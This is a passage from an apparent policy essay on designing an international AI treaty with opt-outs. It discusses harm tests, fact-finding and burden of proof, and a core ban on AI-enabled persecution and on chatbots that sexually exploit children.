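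Small harms can add up. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice recognised that the acts of several states together can create a risk of significant harm. Negotiators should therefore consider what would happen if every state that wanted an opt-out took it. Other countries could tolerate unlabelled AI-generated videos from one small country more easily than from 20 large ones.

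### Governments dispute the facts

A test based on harm is useful only if governments can agree on what is harmful and what caused it. *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (Marques, 2026) discusses the legal difficulties that arise because the workings of many AI systems are hard to understand. A government accused of allowing harm could deny that its country's model was responsible, and investigators might be unable to prove otherwise.

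Harm is hard to define, too. Almost everyone agrees that bodily injury is harm, but The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* notes that the idea is hard to extend further without relying on disputed values. Eriksen's argument that only a democratic authority can settle what counts as harm applies fully here.

Negotiators can reduce the problem by listing the harms in the treaty. They could start with the International Law Commission's list, which covers harm to persons, property and the environment, and add specific harms such as foreign interference in elections. Governments disagree about whether existing law obliges them to prevent harm that travels through computer networks, so an AI agreement would have to state that duty expressly.

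Someone would still have to judge individual cases. Under the 2001 draft articles, if two states cannot agree within six months on how to settle a dispute, either can demand an impartial fact-finding commission. For EU governments that dismantle democracy, Bellamy and Kröger propose that an independent body monitor every member in the same way, and that another body, representing the members' diversity, advise on action. They argue that sanctions should follow a scale set in advance and fall on the government rather than the whole population. An AI agreement could similarly have experts from all regions report on the facts and a conference of the members decide what to do.

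The treaty should also assign the burden of proof. When the possible harm is a global disaster, proof of harm may come too late, so a state that wants to opt out should have to show that its own safeguards are good enough. For lesser harms, the state that complains should provide the evidence. Experts can show that a government is wrong about the facts, which makes it harder to defend an opt-out as harmless. But they cannot decide how much risk is worth taking, and no procedure can force a powerful country to accept the outcome.

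### Grave wrongs that never cross a border

If the test considers only harm to other countries, a government could opt out of a ban on using AI to find and imprison members of an ethnic minority, as long as nobody abroad suffers. Anyone who believes in human rights would find that unacceptable.

Barrett tried to avoid such a result by treating human rights as a global public good. He reasoned that people abroad sympathise with victims, so protecting the victims benefits everyone. Anomaly rejects this because it makes the wrongness of an abuse depend on what people abroad know and feel. A government could then provide the same benefit by hiding a massacre instead of preventing it, and people who approved of an abuse would not count as harmed. He concludes that the case for human rights needs other grounds.

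A better reason is that the test excuses harm only to the people who chose it, and the imprisoned minority did not choose the policy. Mill made the same point about democracy, in which each person is governed "by all the rest" rather than by himself.

Minorities lose votes in every democracy, so the exception should cover only grave wrongs that international law already forbids everywhere, such as murder, torture, slavery and persecution. The bans on these wrongs also resemble the constitutional values that Schimmelfennig thinks a union cannot make optional, whatever their effects across borders.

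The danger is real. In 2020, the research company IPVM published a document describing a test of facial recognition software by the Chinese company Huawei. The software could alert the police when it recognised a member of the Uyghur minority. Huawei said the work was only a test and that nobody had used the system in practice.

The core could forbid governments to use AI to target people for detention or violence because of their ethnicity, religion or political opinions. The camera state could still search a crowd for a murder suspect under its own laws, but using the same cameras to round up a minority would break the core. The exception would cover less of (e). Mill limited his principle to adults, and children do not choose their country's chatbot policy, so the core should forbid chatbots that sexually exploit children. Countries could still decide for themselves whether a 15-year-old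 may have an ordinary companion chatbot.

The governments most likely to commit such wrongs may refuse to sign. If one of them has nuclear weapons or advanced AI developers, excluding it from the whole agreement would put people everywhere at greater risk. Members could offer it a separate agreement on (a) and (b) alone, with no access to shared research and no licences to buy surveillance tools. This would do little for the people it persecutes, but excluding their government from the safety rules would not protect them either.
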